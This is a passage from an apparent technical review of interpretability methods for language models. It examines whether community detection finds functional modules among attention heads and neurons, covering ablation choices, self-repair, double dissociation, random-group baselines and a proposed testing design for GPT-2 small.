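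Passing Xu's test shows only that the model depends on a group of heads, not what the group does. Quirke (2026), in *Necessary, Decodable and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, examines a stricter standard: removing a head must damage a behaviour, the head's activity must encode information about the task, and restoring that activity must repair the damage. As the title indicates, a head can meet all three conditions and still fail a further test of whether its role transfers.

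Other researchers are more optimistic about co-activation. Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models*, identified components with a coherent meaning from features that fire together on just a handful of prompts. Mayner, in *Functioning coactivation, not Fisher, recovers published residual-MLP mechanisms*, grouped simple pieces of a network's weight matrices. Grouping them by co-activation recovered known mechanisms better than grouping them by how they affect the output, contrary to Mayner's prediction. However, Mayner counted two pieces as co-active when both were causally important on the same input. For attention heads, this would mean linking two heads when both are causally important on the same passage, which would avoid counting idle heads as active.

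## Do the detected groups match skills or topics that people recognise?

Researchers can investigate what a group of components does by comparing it with labels people already understand, such as skills or topics. The most direct attempt to do this with community detection found almost no match with the standard categories of human cognition. The mismatch could come from the labels or from how the researchers built the graph, rather than from the model.

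### From skills to weights

Bhandari, Chen and Gao (2025), in *Unraveling the cognitive patterns of Large Language Models through module communities*, studied three related models of about 7 billion parameters each: Meta's Llama-2, its chat version, and Vicuna, another chat model built on Llama. The nodes in their network are whole weight matrices, seven per layer, with four in the attention heads and three in the MLP. The paper calls each matrix a module, meaning only a piece of the architecture.

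They connected the matrices to skills in four steps:

1. They took 53 skills from cognitive science, such as working memory, planning, reading and empathy. These fall into four categories: memory and attention, executive function, language, and social cognition.
2. They asked ChatGPT 3.5 which of these skills each question requires, for up to 100 questions from each of 174 multiple-choice datasets.
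3. They pruned the model separately for each dataset. The pruning tool estimates how much the loss would change without each weight, then deletes the weights that matter least.
4. They scored the importance of each matrix to each dataset by the share of its weights that survived. They lowered the scores for datasets where pruning changed the model's accuracy a lot.

Datasets then serve as the bridge between skills and matrices:

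*link between a skill and a matrix = sum over datasets of (questions that need the skill × importance of the matrix)*

*link between two matrices = sum over skills of (the skill's link to one × its link to the other)*

The last step, called a projection, turns a network with two kinds of node into a network with one kind by linking nodes that share partners. Projecting the other way gives a network of skills, where two skills are strongly linked if they rely on the same matrices. Bhandari and colleagues ran the Louvain algorithm on both networks.

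In the network of skills, the communities did not match the four cognitive categories. The adjusted Rand index (ARI) stayed close to chance, between about −0.05 and 0.08, for all three models, whatever the method or amount of pruning. In the network of matrices, the communities differed in their mix of skills (chi-square test, p < 0.05 in every setting).

These findings are compatible because a community of matrices could be linked most strongly to planning, reading and empathy, for example, a distinctive mixture that cuts across three of the four categories. Bhandari and colleagues conclude that language models don't localise skills as the human brain does. They compare the models to the brains of birds and small mammals, where specialised regions depend heavily on one another.

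### What the projection creates by itself

The different skill mixtures are much less surprising given how the links were made. Suppose every matrix had the same mixture of skills, and matrices differed only in overall importance. The link between two matrices would then be proportional to the product of their overall importance, which is exactly what modularity's null model predicts, so every partition would have a Q of zero. Apart from noise, Louvain can therefore find communities in this network only through differences in skill mixture. Testing for those differences afterwards mostly confirms that the algorithm worked.

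The chi-square test also detects tiny differences when the counts are large. If a skill made up 10 percent of 10,000 counts in one community and 11 percent of 10,000 in another, p would be about 0.02. A better baseline would be to shuffle ChatGPT's skill lists among the datasets, rebuild the network and repeat the test. If the shuffled version also gave p below 0.05, the original result would be weak evidence about skills.

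A projection can also link matrices that the model never uses for the same dataset. Suppose matrix X matters only for mathematics problems and matrix Y only for questions about metaphors, and ChatGPT lists "reasoning" for all 100 questions in each dataset. X and Y each have a link of 100 to reasoning, so their link to each other is 100 × 100 = 10,000. Two matrices that both matter for a third dataset, where 50 questions need only empathy, have a link of just 50 × 50 = 2,500, even though the model uses them for the same questions. The null model corrects for part of this, because X and Y would have strong links to many other matrices too.

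Projecting also makes a network very dense. Bhandari and colleagues therefore thinned out the links at random in a way that preserves the network's overall structure, but the result varies from one attempt to the next. They combined 100 runs of Louvain to get stable communities, but every run used the same thinned network, so this averages out the randomness in Louvain but not in the thinning.

The mismatch with cognitive categories has a similar problem. If ChatGPT lists two skills for exactly the same questions, the formula gives them identical links to every matrix, whatever happens inside Llama-2. Reasoning (an executive skill) and comprehension (a language skill) could easily end up in the same group this way. So the near-zero ARI may reflect how exam questions combine skills, or how ChatGPT labels them, rather than how the models are organised. Some labels, such as auditory processing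 speed, are also hard to apply to a written question.

### Does training the matching community help?

Bhandari and colleagues also tested the communities by fine-tuning (further training on a specific dataset). They matched each community to datasets with a similar skill mixture, then trained only the matrices in that community. They compared this with training a random set of matrices of equal size, training all the matrices, and doing no training.

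Training all the matrices gave the highest accuracy. Training only the matching community gave no clear advantage in accuracy over training the random set, even though the community's weights changed more.

This counts against the idea that each community is the natural place to improve its own skills, but the "random" set used for comparison may have been too similar to the communities. It replaced each matrix with one of the same type only one or two layers away. This controls well for type and depth, but neighbouring layers may do similar work. If a skill depended on a region spanning several layers, the community and its replacement could both lie inside that region and perform equally well.

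Fine-tuning also measures where a model can learn a skill, which may differ from where it already performs that skill. A model might learn a skill through many different parts, even if only one of them handles it now. A more direct test would be to remove each community and record on which datasets the model's performance drops.

### Grouping neurons by what they respond to

In *Emergent Modularity in Pre-trained Transformers*, Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2023) looked for functional groups without using a modularity score. They studied T5 and Switch Transformer, two older models from Google. T5 is an ordinary dense transformer, and Switch Transformer is a mixture-of-experts model that sends each token to one expert per layer.

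They wrote 576 yes-or-no tests of what a neuron might detect. 529 concern which of two senses a word has in a sentence, 39 concern whether a fact of some type is true, and 8 come from language tasks such as judging sentiment. For each test, they picked out the 1 percent of neurons in a layer whose activity best predicted the answer, then checked whether these neurons were concentrated in particular groups. They used Switch Transformer's existing experts as its groups, and for T5 they used a method that groups correlated neurons without changing what the model computes.

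The table shows the percentage of groups that held more of these specialised neurons than chance predicts, at p below 0.001.

| Model and groups | Word senses | Facts | Tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| T5 before training, random groups | 1.6 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| T5, random groups | 25.2 | 6.1 | 0.7 |
| T5, groups of correlated neurons | 33.8 | 21.4 | 12.0 |
| Switch Transformer, random groups | 22.6 | 5.2 | 0.3 |
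| Switch Transformer, its own experts | 35.4 | 26.0 | 21.9 |

At that threshold, random groups should pass about one time in a thousand, but for word senses in T5 they passed one time in four, because the test wrongly treats the 529 word-sense questions as independent. If the same few neurons do well on many of the questions, any group containing those neurons will pass. The real groups should therefore be compared with random groups in the same trained model. By that comparison, their advantage is modest for word senses but large for facts and tasks.

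Zhang, Zeng and colleagues also tested what happens when groups of neurons in T5 are disrupted. They divided the neurons in each of the last four layers into 96 groups and ranked the groups by how well their neurons predicted the answers on four tasks. Adding random noise to the top 10 percent of these groups, about 3 percent of those in the whole model, cut average accuracy by nearly 30 percent, to roughly the level of guessing. When they added noise to more than 6 percent of the neurons, disrupting whole groups lowered accuracy more than disrupting the same number of individually selected neurons.

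They take this as a sign that the neurons in a group cooperate. It could also happen because each group contains near-copies of the same neuron, which dropout may produce in image classifiers. The damage also extended to five tasks they hadn't used to rank the groups. That suggests the groups do something general, which makes it harder to say they have a specific function. They didn't check whether the model could still tell word senses or facts apart.

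In one experiment, the last four layers of Switch Transformer were restricted to certain experts, and the model was then fine-tuned on 128 examples per task. Average accuracy over seven tasks was 74.5 percent with only the experts that specialised in the task, 72.8 percent with an equal number of other experts, and 73.2 percent with no restriction. The specialised experts did better than the others on all seven tasks, but by less than half a percentage point on three of them. So the specialisation seems to be real, but the model did nearly as well with other experts.

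### Finding topics and neurons together

The 576 tests required people to decide in advance what to look for. Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Decoupled Function Modules in Large Language Models*, avoid this by grouping neurons and texts at the same time. They recorded how active every MLP neuron was on a varied set of texts, in three Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. Their algorithm assigns each neuron and each text to one of K modules so as to maximise

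*average activity of each module's neurons on its own texts × balance*

where balance is K divided by the sum, over modules, of 1 / (neurons × texts). Without the second factor, the best solution might be one huge module and many tiny ones. With four neurons and four texts, for example, two modules of two neurons and two texts each have a balance of 2 / (1/4 + 1/4) = 4. A module of three neurons and three texts plus one of a single neuron and text has a balance of only 1.8. The uneven split would win only if its average activity were more than 2.2 times as high. The method therefore favours modules of similar size, and could miss a small circuit next to a large one.

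The algorithm starts from an ordinary clustering. It moves one neuron at a time to whichever module raises the score most, then does the same for the texts, and repeats until nothing moves. It scored higher than five standard clustering methods, but it was the only one designed to maximise this score.

A more informative test used seven human labels, including coding, mathematics, translation and writing. Yu and colleagues averaged the activity in each module and trained a simple classifier to predict a text's label from those averages. In the 7-billion-parameter model with 15 modules, the classifier was right on 82.4 percent of new texts, compared with 79.1 percent for the best other clustering method. With five modules, the figures were 60.0 and 52.5 percent.

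The modules clearly contain information about topic, but ordinary clustering captures most of it too. The comparison doesn't include random groups of neurons, which might also do fairly well. The algorithm returns K modules for any K, so it would return modules even for a model that has none.

Yu and colleagues named each module by having a language model summarise the texts that activated it most. With 10 modules, one was about programming and another about writing in general. With 20, there were separate modules for debugging and software systems, and for creative, formal and professional writing. This looks like a hierarchy of skills, though dividing the texts more finely would tend to produce narrower topics anyway.

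Their main experiments record activity without disturbing any module, so the results support the statistical claim about these groups but not the causal one.

*EMO* (2026) tries to build such groups into a mixture-of-experts model by making it route all the tokens of a document through a shared pool of experts during training. The experts came to align with subject areas without any topic labels, and a small fraction of them remained effective when the others were removed. Removing experts is a form of intervention, so this evidence goes beyond matching labels. Training can therefore produce groups that people recognise, though ordinary transformers may not have them.

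### Starting from the concept

You can also start with a concept and look for the heads involved in it. Su, Kempe and Ullrich (2025), in *From Concepts to Components*, represent a concept as a direction in the residual stream. They score each head by how closely its output points in that direction, averaged over texts that involve the concept, and call the few highest-scoring heads the concept's module. To test the module, they multiply the output of its heads by a constant.

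For "French", they selected 5 of the 208 heads in Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model. The original model answered 85 percent of 3,188 French questions in French. With s set to −1, that share fell to 1.7 percent, and the model answered in English. In a vision transformer, a similar change to three heads stopped the model from recognising a chosen type of object, though it still recognised most other types.

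These are large effects, and the vision result is also fairly specific. But setting s to −1 makes the heads push the model away from French as hard as they previously pushed towards it, so the experiment shows that five heads are enough to steer the language of the answer. Setting s to 0 would remove the heads and show how much the model normally needs them. The main experiments also don't include random heads for comparison.

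The evidence is weaker for more abstract concepts. Amplifying five "reasoning" heads raised accuracy on 1,319 school mathematics problems from 84.6 to 85.4 percent in Llama-3.1-8B, and from 54.4 to 56.7 percent in Gemma-7B. The improvement for Llama is about 11 more correct answers, which could easily be chance.

The method scores each head separately, so the heads in a module may not be linked. It also misses heads that do necessary work early on but write in other directions, such as a head that detects which language the question is in. It therefore can't replace community detection, but it could help test the communities found. If Su and colleagues' French heads fell into one community more often than other heads from the same layers, that community would have a plausible label.

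### Why labels are not the right answer

Network scientists have argued for years about whether labels can be used to confirm that communities are correct. In *Defining and Evaluating Network Communities based on Ground-truth* (2012), Yang and Leskovec collected 230 networks whose nodes have stated group memberships. They treated groups with a common function as the ground truth and used them to evaluate 13 definitions of a community.

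In *Community detection in networks: Structural communities versus ground truth* (2014), Hric, Darst and Fortunato compared such labels with the communities that popular algorithms find. They report a poor match for every method they tried, and question whether links alone can reveal hidden properties of nodes. Links sometimes do, as with language in the Belgian phone network. But if a label has little effect on the links, no algorithm can recover it from them, however important the label is.

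Peel, Larremore and Clauset make a more basic objection in *The ground truth about metadata and community detection in networks*. We know the correct groups in an artificial network because someone placed the links according to them, but for a real network we usually know neither the correct groups nor the process that produced the links. They prove that different groupings could have produced the same network, so we can't tell from the links which one is correct. They also prove that no algorithm is better than any other on average across all possible problems.

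A near-zero match like the one in Llama-2 could therefore have any of these causes:

- **The labels are unsuitable.** Categories from human psychology may not describe how a language model divides its work, or the labelling may be inaccurate.
- **The groups have a function that the labels don't cover.** Copying repeated text is useful in code, translation and conversation alike, so Wang's induction community might match no cognitive category, even though removing it destroys copying.
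- **The graph leaves out the relevant relationship.** Links based on shared datasets can't separate two skills that always occur in the same datasets.
- **The algorithm missed the groups.** Maximising modularity can merge small groups into larger ones.
- **There are no groups to find.**

The ARI would be about the same in every case, so it can't tell you which explanation is right.

A high match can also mislead, because labels often correlate with something simpler, such as depth. Suppose a researcher has labelled 20 previous-token heads and 20 induction heads, with 18 of the previous-token heads in the first half of the model's layers and 18 of the induction heads in the second half. Splitting the heads into early and late layers, without looking at what they do, would give an ARI of 0.63, well above the 0.35 that Xu found between clusters and known head types in Pythia.

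Shuffling the labels among heads in the same layer would show how much of the match between groups and labels comes from depth. If the real labels match the groups better than the shuffled ones do, heads with the same label tend to be in the same group, but this doesn't show that the model uses what the group produces.

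## How should a claimed module be tested?

Labels can't establish that a community does anything, so a researcher eventually has to remove it and measure the damage. But removal has pitfalls of its own. Anyone who tries enough groups will find one whose removal looks harmful, and real harm can come from something other than the loss of a function. A convincing test has five steps, each of which catches a different error:

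1. Choose the graph, the algorithm and the predicted effect before seeing any results. This stops a researcher from trying many groups and reporting the best one.
2. Compare the communities with those in shuffled graphs, which catches groups that chance alone would produce.
3. Repeat the search with other seeds, algorithms, thresholds and texts. This catches groups that depend on an arbitrary choice.
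4. Remove each community and compare the damage with that from other groups, which catches groups with dense links but no function.
5. Repeat the test on new inputs and in other models. This catches results that hold for only one set of prompts or one training run.

### Before the intervention

Suppose a researcher tries five thresholds, three algorithms and four values of the resolution parameter γ. That makes 60 partitions, and if each has five communities, there are 300 groups to test. Even if none of them has a function, about 15 will do more damage when ablated than 95 percent of random groups.

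A researcher can't always decide everything in advance. Xu, for example, used known head types to choose which group to remove, then tested that group on the same batch of passages used to find it. In such cases, the baseline should repeat the selection step. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) does this for small sets of heads by exchanging labels within pairs of examples and repeating the entire search. For communities, a researcher can shuffle the graph, run the same algorithm, pick a group by the same rule and remove it. Removing the real group should do more damage than removing the groups picked from shuffled graphs.

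The second step is the link-shuffling test described earlier. A graph that fails it may still contain a real module, but the researcher has no grounds to claim that the whole model divides into communities.

For the third step, the researcher can look for a core of heads that stay together in, say, 90 percent of runs. That core is a safer group to remove than the community from any single run. Some choices make little difference. When Wang estimated the spread of GPT-2's scores in another way, 987 links passed instead of 1,051, and all but one were in the original graph. Switching from the composition score to the Projection Kernel would be a harder test, because the two measures differ on which pairs are strongest.

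The researcher should also repeat the removals on the alternative partitions, because two nearly identical partitions can give different results if the head that moves between modules is important, such as GPT-2's previous-token head L4H11.

### What should replace a head's output?

An experimenter removes a head by replacing its output with another value. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025), a study of attention heads in reasoning models, splits the output into an average over reference texts and a deviation that depends on the current text. Suppose a head's output along one direction averages 5 and is 7 on the current text. Zero ablation replaces the 7 with 0. Mean ablation replaces it with 5, removing only the 2 that depends on this text. Resample ablation replaces it with the head's output on some other text, perhaps 4, which also brings in information about that text.

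| Ablation | What replaces the output | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | Zero | Also removes the constant part, which later layers may rely on |
| Mean | The average over reference texts | Depends on the reference texts, and the head may never produce this value itself |
| Resample | The output on a random text | Adds misleading information, so results vary between draws |
| Counterfactual | The output on a matching prompt with key words changed | Misses anything that is the same in both prompts |
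| Optimal | The constant that gives the lowest loss | Requires a search for that constant |

Zero ablation is the most drastic kind of ablation. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) explains that zeroing a head with no role in a task can still push later components that do have a role into states they don't normally encounter. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) treats zero and mean ablation as different doses of the same intervention. The dose grows with the distance between the replacement and the component's usual values, so two ablations of the same head can differ in strength as well as in kind.

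Milder ablation methods can miss real effects. In preliminary experiments for *Thinking Sparks!*, mean ablation often barely distinguished one group of heads from another. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) points out that counterfactual ablation can miss a head whose output is the same on both prompts. For example, if the prompts are sentences about Mary and John with the names exchanged, a head that recognises this type of sentence has the same output on both, so swapping its outputs changes nothing, even if the task depends on it.

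Optimal ablation is useful for borderline cases. It replaces the module's activations with the constants that do the least damage, so a poor choice of constants can't explain any damage that remains. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) compares it with the other methods.

A reasonable policy is to name one ablation method in advance, with mean ablation as the default, and to report zero and resample ablation as checks. If only one method produces the effect, the replacement activations may be causing it.

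### When other components hide the damage

Removing an important head can have little effect because other components make up for the loss. Researchers call this self-repair. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured it by comparing how much a head directly adds to the correct token's logit with how much that logit falls when the head is removed. If a head adds 0.5 but the logit falls by only 0.2, the rest of the model has made up 0.3.

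Self-repair has been found on ordinary text in models of several families and sizes, mostly for heads in later layers. It was usually incomplete, and it varied so much between tokens that the model sometimes did better without the head. At least three mechanisms can cause it.

The simplest reason a model can partly compensate for a removed head is LayerNorm, which rescales the residual stream to a standard size before the model uses it. Removing a head usually shortens the residual stream vector, so LayerNorm enlarges what remains. Suppose the correct token's logit is 10, and the head contributes 0.5 of that. If removing the head makes everything else grow by 2 percent, the remaining 9.5 becomes 9.69, so the logit falls by 0.31 instead of 0.5. Rushing and Nanda estimate very roughly that this offsets around 30 percent of a head's direct contribution. Zero ablation changes the vector's length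 the most, so they suggest avoiding it or holding LayerNorm's scaling fixed during the ablation.

Apparent repair can also come from components that normally oppose the head. If a head adds 1 to a logit and later neurons respond by subtracting 0.7, removing the head removes both effects, so the logit falls by only 0.3. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* argues that some supposed self-repair is opposition already present in the intact model. In GPT-2's name-copying task, *Copy Suppression* (2023) traces 39 percent of the self-repair after the name-mover heads are removed to two heads that normally suppress copying.

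The third cause is real backups, which are heads that take over a removed head's job. They matter most for testing a community. If the backups are inside the community, removing the whole group exposes the function. If they are outside it, the community looks unimportant because the partition has split a functional unit.

To check for this, an experimenter can remove the community first and then each remaining head in turn. Gong and colleagues tested this approach on eight documented backups for GPT-2's name movers. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, ranking heads by the damage from removing each one alone scored 0.60 with zero ablation and 0.75 with mean ablation. Ranking them by the damage from removing each one after the name movers had been removed scored at least 0.94 with all four replacement methods tested.

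Rushing and Nanda mention informally that induction heads don't seem to be self-repaired. This looks inconsistent with a result in GPT-2 medium, where removing the top five induction heads hardly affects copying, but the model could just have many more than five. Rushing and Nanda also measured only direct contributions to the logit, which can't capture everything earlier heads do.

### When the damage isn't specific

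Removing a group of heads that the model needs for everything will harm whichever task the experimenter measures, so the group can look specialised when it isn't. The standard remedy is to test for a double dissociation, in which removing each of two groups harms only that group's own task.

The numbers in this table are invented. They show the percentage of performance lost on two tasks, copying repeated text and choosing a year later than a given one.

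| Heads removed (invented numbers) | Copying | Comparing years |
|---|---|---|
| Community 1 | 60 | 55 |
| Community 2 | 8 | 50 |
| Community 3 | 65 | 6 |
| Most damaging of 99 random groups | 10 | 9 |

Removing community 1 damages copying six times as much as removing the most damaging random group, so someone who measured only copying might call it a copying module. But removing it harms the other task almost as much, so its heads may do something general, such as tracking word positions. Communities 2 and 3 do show a double dissociation.

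Damaging community 2 impairs the comparison of years but not copying. That result alone would be weaker evidence, because comparing years might be the more fragile task, the first to suffer from any moderate damage. Damaging community 3 has the opposite effect, which rules out this explanation.

It is safer to compare how different communities affect the same task than to compare how one community affects different tasks. Whether a 50 percent loss on one task is worse than an 8 percent loss on another depends on how the tasks are scored. But if ablating community 3 harms copying more than ablating community 2 does, that remains true under any rescaling that preserves the order of copying scores.

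Some real modules can't pass a double dissociation test. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) examined off-by-one addition, in which the prompt's examples teach the model to answer 7 for 3 + 3. With three ablation methods, removing certain heads cut the rate of off-by-one answers to zero and raised the rate of standard answers to 100 percent. Disrupting standard addition while sparing off-by-one addition is probably impossible, because a model that couldn't add would presumably fail at both. The two tasks in a double dissociation therefore shouldn't depend on each other.

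The conclusion can also depend on the measure. *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (2025) compared circuits for tasks that require knowledge of linguistic form with circuits for tasks that require using language. It found no sign that the two kinds were separate when it measured the overlap between circuits, but some evidence that they were when it tested whether one task's circuit could perform another task.

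### How many random groups are enough?

If a community is no different from random groups, it is equally likely to take any place in a ranking by damage. With k random groups, the p-value is

*p = (1 + number of random groups that do at least as much damage) / (k + 1)*

With k random groups, the smallest possible p-value is 1/(k + 1). Wang and Xu used five random groups, so their p-value could not fall below 1/6, or about 0.17, however large the community's effect. Reaching 0.05 takes at least 19 random groups, and reaching 0.01 takes at least 99. With only those minimum numbers, the community's effect must be larger than that of every random group.

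A z-score does not fully avoid this limit, because five random groups give only a rough estimate of the standard deviation. If the effects of random groups follow a bell curve, a z-score of 2 based on five of them corresponds to a p-value of about 0.07, rather than the usual 0.02. Xu's two tests with random heads from the same layers had z-scores of about 2 for loss, so they provide weaker evidence than a z-score of 2 usually would.

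Testing several communities requires a correction for multiple tests. The simplest, Bonferroni's, divides the threshold by the number of tests. With five communities and an overall threshold of 0.05, each community needs a p-value of 0.01 or less, which requires at least 99 random groups per community. An overall threshold of 0.01 requires at least 499. Testing five communities on three tasks each makes 15 tests, so an overall threshold of 0.05 requires at least 299 random groups per test. In a model with hundreds of communities, it may be more sensible to control the false discovery rate, as Wang does for links, and accept that a few of the reported modules will be false.

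A small p-value doesn't make an effect important. With thousands of random groups for comparison, a community will pass the test even if ablating it does only slightly more damage than ablating almost any one of them, so the p-value has to be reported with the size of the damage.

### Stronger competition than random heads

Beating random heads is a low bar when most heads have little to do with the task. A community should also face groups of equal size that a simpler method would have chosen:

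- **The most important single heads.** Remove heads one at a time, rank them by damage, and take the top 30 if the community has 30. This ranking will miss backups, so a second version should choose each head after removing the ones already picked.
- **The neighbours of a known head.** For GPT-2's induction community, this is the comparison suggested earlier, with the heads most strongly linked to the five known induction heads.
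- **Whole layers.** A community of 30 heads in GPT-2 could compete with two and a half adjacent layers. If the layers do as much damage, depth may explain the result.
- **Circuits for other tasks.** *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) uses these to check whether a circuit is specific to its task. They are tougher opponents than random heads because they are known to do something.

Comparing a group of heads with the whole layers it came from can also show how concentrated a function is. Xu's 25-head group in Pythia made up 45 percent of the 56 heads in its seven layers, and removing it did 72 percent as much damage as removing all 56.

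A community doesn't have to come out ahead in all these comparisons. The list of important single heads comes from measuring the task, whereas the community comes from a graph that contains no information about the task. If removing either one does equal damage to performance on the task, community detection has identified in advance important heads that would otherwise have taken a targeted search to find.

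### Formal tests from circuit research

Researchers who study circuits have already turned some of these ideas into statistical tests. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, define a circuit as a set of connections between components and set three strict standards:

- **Equivalence:** the circuit on its own should outperform the full model about as often as the full model outperforms it.
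- **Independence:** once the circuit is gone, the remaining model's scores should have no relationship to the full model's scores.
- **Minimality:** no connection in the circuit should matter as little as a random connection added to it.

These tests were applied to six circuits from earlier work. Two are in transformers that a program called Tracr builds to carry out known instructions. Another performs the docstring task, which is to predict the next variable name in a computer program's documentation.

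| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two Tracr circuits | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Induction, small transformer | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Docstring, small transformer | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Name copying, GPT-2 small | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Comparing years, GPT-2 small | Fail | Fail | Fail |

The two GPT-2 circuits are among the best studied in any language model, so failing these tests isn't enough to dismiss a community. Both circuits also contained unnecessary parts, since Shi and colleagues could remove about 20 percent of the connections in the name-copying circuit and about half of those in the year-comparison circuit with little effect on how well each circuit matched the model.

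They also propose two looser tests, which are easier to apply to communities. A circuit passes the sufficiency test if it alone reproduces the model's behaviour better than random circuits do, and the partial necessity test if removing it does more damage than removing random circuits. With their settings, a circuit has to beat at least 96 of 100 random circuits. All four circuits that researchers had discovered in trained models passed the partial necessity test against random circuits from the rest of the model, but the docstring circuit failed when the random circuits could come from anywhere in the model.

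The ablation method affected these results too. With counterfactual ablation, but not zero ablation, removing the circuit for copying names or comparing years did more damage than removing the entire model. Shi and colleagues conclude that the damage from removing a circuit isn't enough to judge it.

A circuit passes Shi and colleagues' strict tests for equivalence and independence when they detect no significant problem, so a small test set makes passing easier. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't study how often the tests miss a real difference. Minimality is a poor standard for a group that contains backups, because each backup looks unnecessary while the others are still there.

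### Several groups can pass

Even if a group passes every test, other groups might pass too. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025, *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*) trained networks small enough for them to check a very large share of the possible explanations. One network, with two hidden layers of three neurons each, computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. It contained 85 different circuits, each of which computed XOR perfectly on its own. On average, a circuit had 536 consistent interpretations of its neurons as logic gates.

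The problem grew with network size. The median number of explanations rose from 38 with two neurons per hidden layer to 910,000 with five. Training a network on several logic functions at once reduced the number, at least up to four functions. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

These are toy networks, and Méloux and colleagues accept that large language models may behave differently, though they think someone would have to show why. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) argues that language models have the same problem. If a model's answer depends on a sum of contributions from many connections, different sets of connections can have nearly the same sum. For example, if the contributions are 3, 2, 2 and 1, and the right answer requires a total above 3.5, then the 3 and the 1 are enough, and so are the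 two 2s. The paper proves that circuits with little overlap can exist for the same task, assuming that the model is roughly linear around the inputs in question.

If a model still performs a task when only one community is kept, that community can do the task, but another group of heads might do it equally well. Removing GPT-2's induction community is more informative. It destroys nearly all copying, so the heads outside the community can't do much copying by themselves. But many other groups would also pass this test, including any larger group that contains the community's 30 heads. A partition also can't represent two circuits that share heads.

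Méloux and colleagues don't conclude that explanations are useless if they aren't unique. They discuss the option of asking only whether an explanation predicts or controls behaviour, and a community could meet that standard without being unique.

### Models with known answers

Any of these tests could be unreliable, so it helps to try them on models whose modules are known. In Tracr's models, the correct circuit is known exactly. Shi and colleagues used two Tracr models, one that reverses a sequence and one that calculates the share of tokens that are the letter x. InterpBench, a later collection, contains small transformers trained to follow a known circuit, so their weights look more like those of ordinary models than Tracr's do.

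A good test of community detection would use a model that runs two programs and check whether the communities match them, first when the programs use separate heads and then when they share some. A model that runs only one program is a weaker test because community detection needs at least two modules to tell apart.

Researchers can also plant a module in a graph. They could shuffle GPT-2's links, choose ten heads at random, and add links among them until the algorithm puts them in a community of their own. This would show how densely linked a group must be for the method to find it. If the algorithm still merges the ten heads into a larger community when they have every permitted link between them, then the absence of small communities in GPT-2 is little evidence that it has no small modules.

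Untrained models can serve as a negative control, since they have no learned modules to find. Their composition scores are close to chance, so Wang's rule for selecting links might select almost no links. A fair comparison would therefore keep the 717 highest-scoring pairs of heads. Any community structure in that graph would come from the architecture or the method.

Researchers who use an untrained model as a baseline should check that it is untrained. Wang found that the public files labelled as step 0 of Pythia-2.8B's training contain the weights of the finished model, so anyone who used them as a random baseline would have compared the trained model with itself.

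### New inputs and new models

A claimed module should be tested on new inputs that vary in length, wording and subject, because rewording the same prompts isn't a strong test of whether a result holds up. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) finds that a circuit discovered on one variant of a task often fails on another, for example when sentences change from active to passive. In a task where Qwen2.5-7B had to track items at different positions in a list, circuits for neighbouring positions shared 60 to 76 percent of their connections, while those for the first and eighth positions shared 41 percent.

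The heads that perform a given function will differ in a new model, so the researcher has to rerun the whole procedure and test whether some community again performs the predicted function.

### A design for GPT-2's five communities

Here is how the full procedure could work for the five communities in Wang's graph of GPT-2 small.

1. **Fix the groups.** Run Louvain 1,000 times on the 717 links and take the core of each community. Repeat with Leiden, nearby values of γ and the Projection Kernel, and record which heads change groups. Publish the lists of heads before removing any.
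2. **Test the graph.** Compare its modularity and the agreement between runs with those of 1,000 shuffled graphs.
3. **Write down one prediction for each community.** For the induction community, the prediction is a loss of copying. For each of the other four, remove the community on half of a large sample of ordinary text and look for the kind of token whose loss rises most relative to random groups. The prediction might be that the model will stop closing quotation marks, for instance.
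4. **Remove each community on the other half of the text and on new prompts.** Use mean ablation, with 999 random groups that have the same number of heads in each layer. With five predictions, each has to reach 0.01, so at most nine of the 999 random groups may do as much damage as the community.
5. **Measure every community on all five predicted tasks.** Each should harm its own task more than any other community does, and should harm the other tasks no more than random groups usually do.
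6. **Run the rival groups and the other ablation methods.** If a community seems to do nothing, remove it together with each remaining head to look for backups.
7. **Start again with another GPT-2 small trained from a different seed.**

Completing sentences about Mary and John would be a poor task to pair with copying in step 5. Two of the three name-mover heads are in the induction community, and the known circuit for completing these sentences also uses induction heads. Removing the community should therefore harm both tasks, which wouldn't be evidence against the community being a module. Comparing years is probably a better choice, because GPT-2 small can do it and it doesn't obviously require copying.

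The fourth and fifth steps need about 25,000 short evaluations. Wang's removals took minutes per model on one consumer graphics card, so running the whole design might take hours or days.

The other four communities are most likely to fail at the third step. If removing a community raises the loss a little on every kind of token, the researcher has no prediction to test. The researcher should report it as a structural community without a known function, and still count it among the five when stating how many passed.
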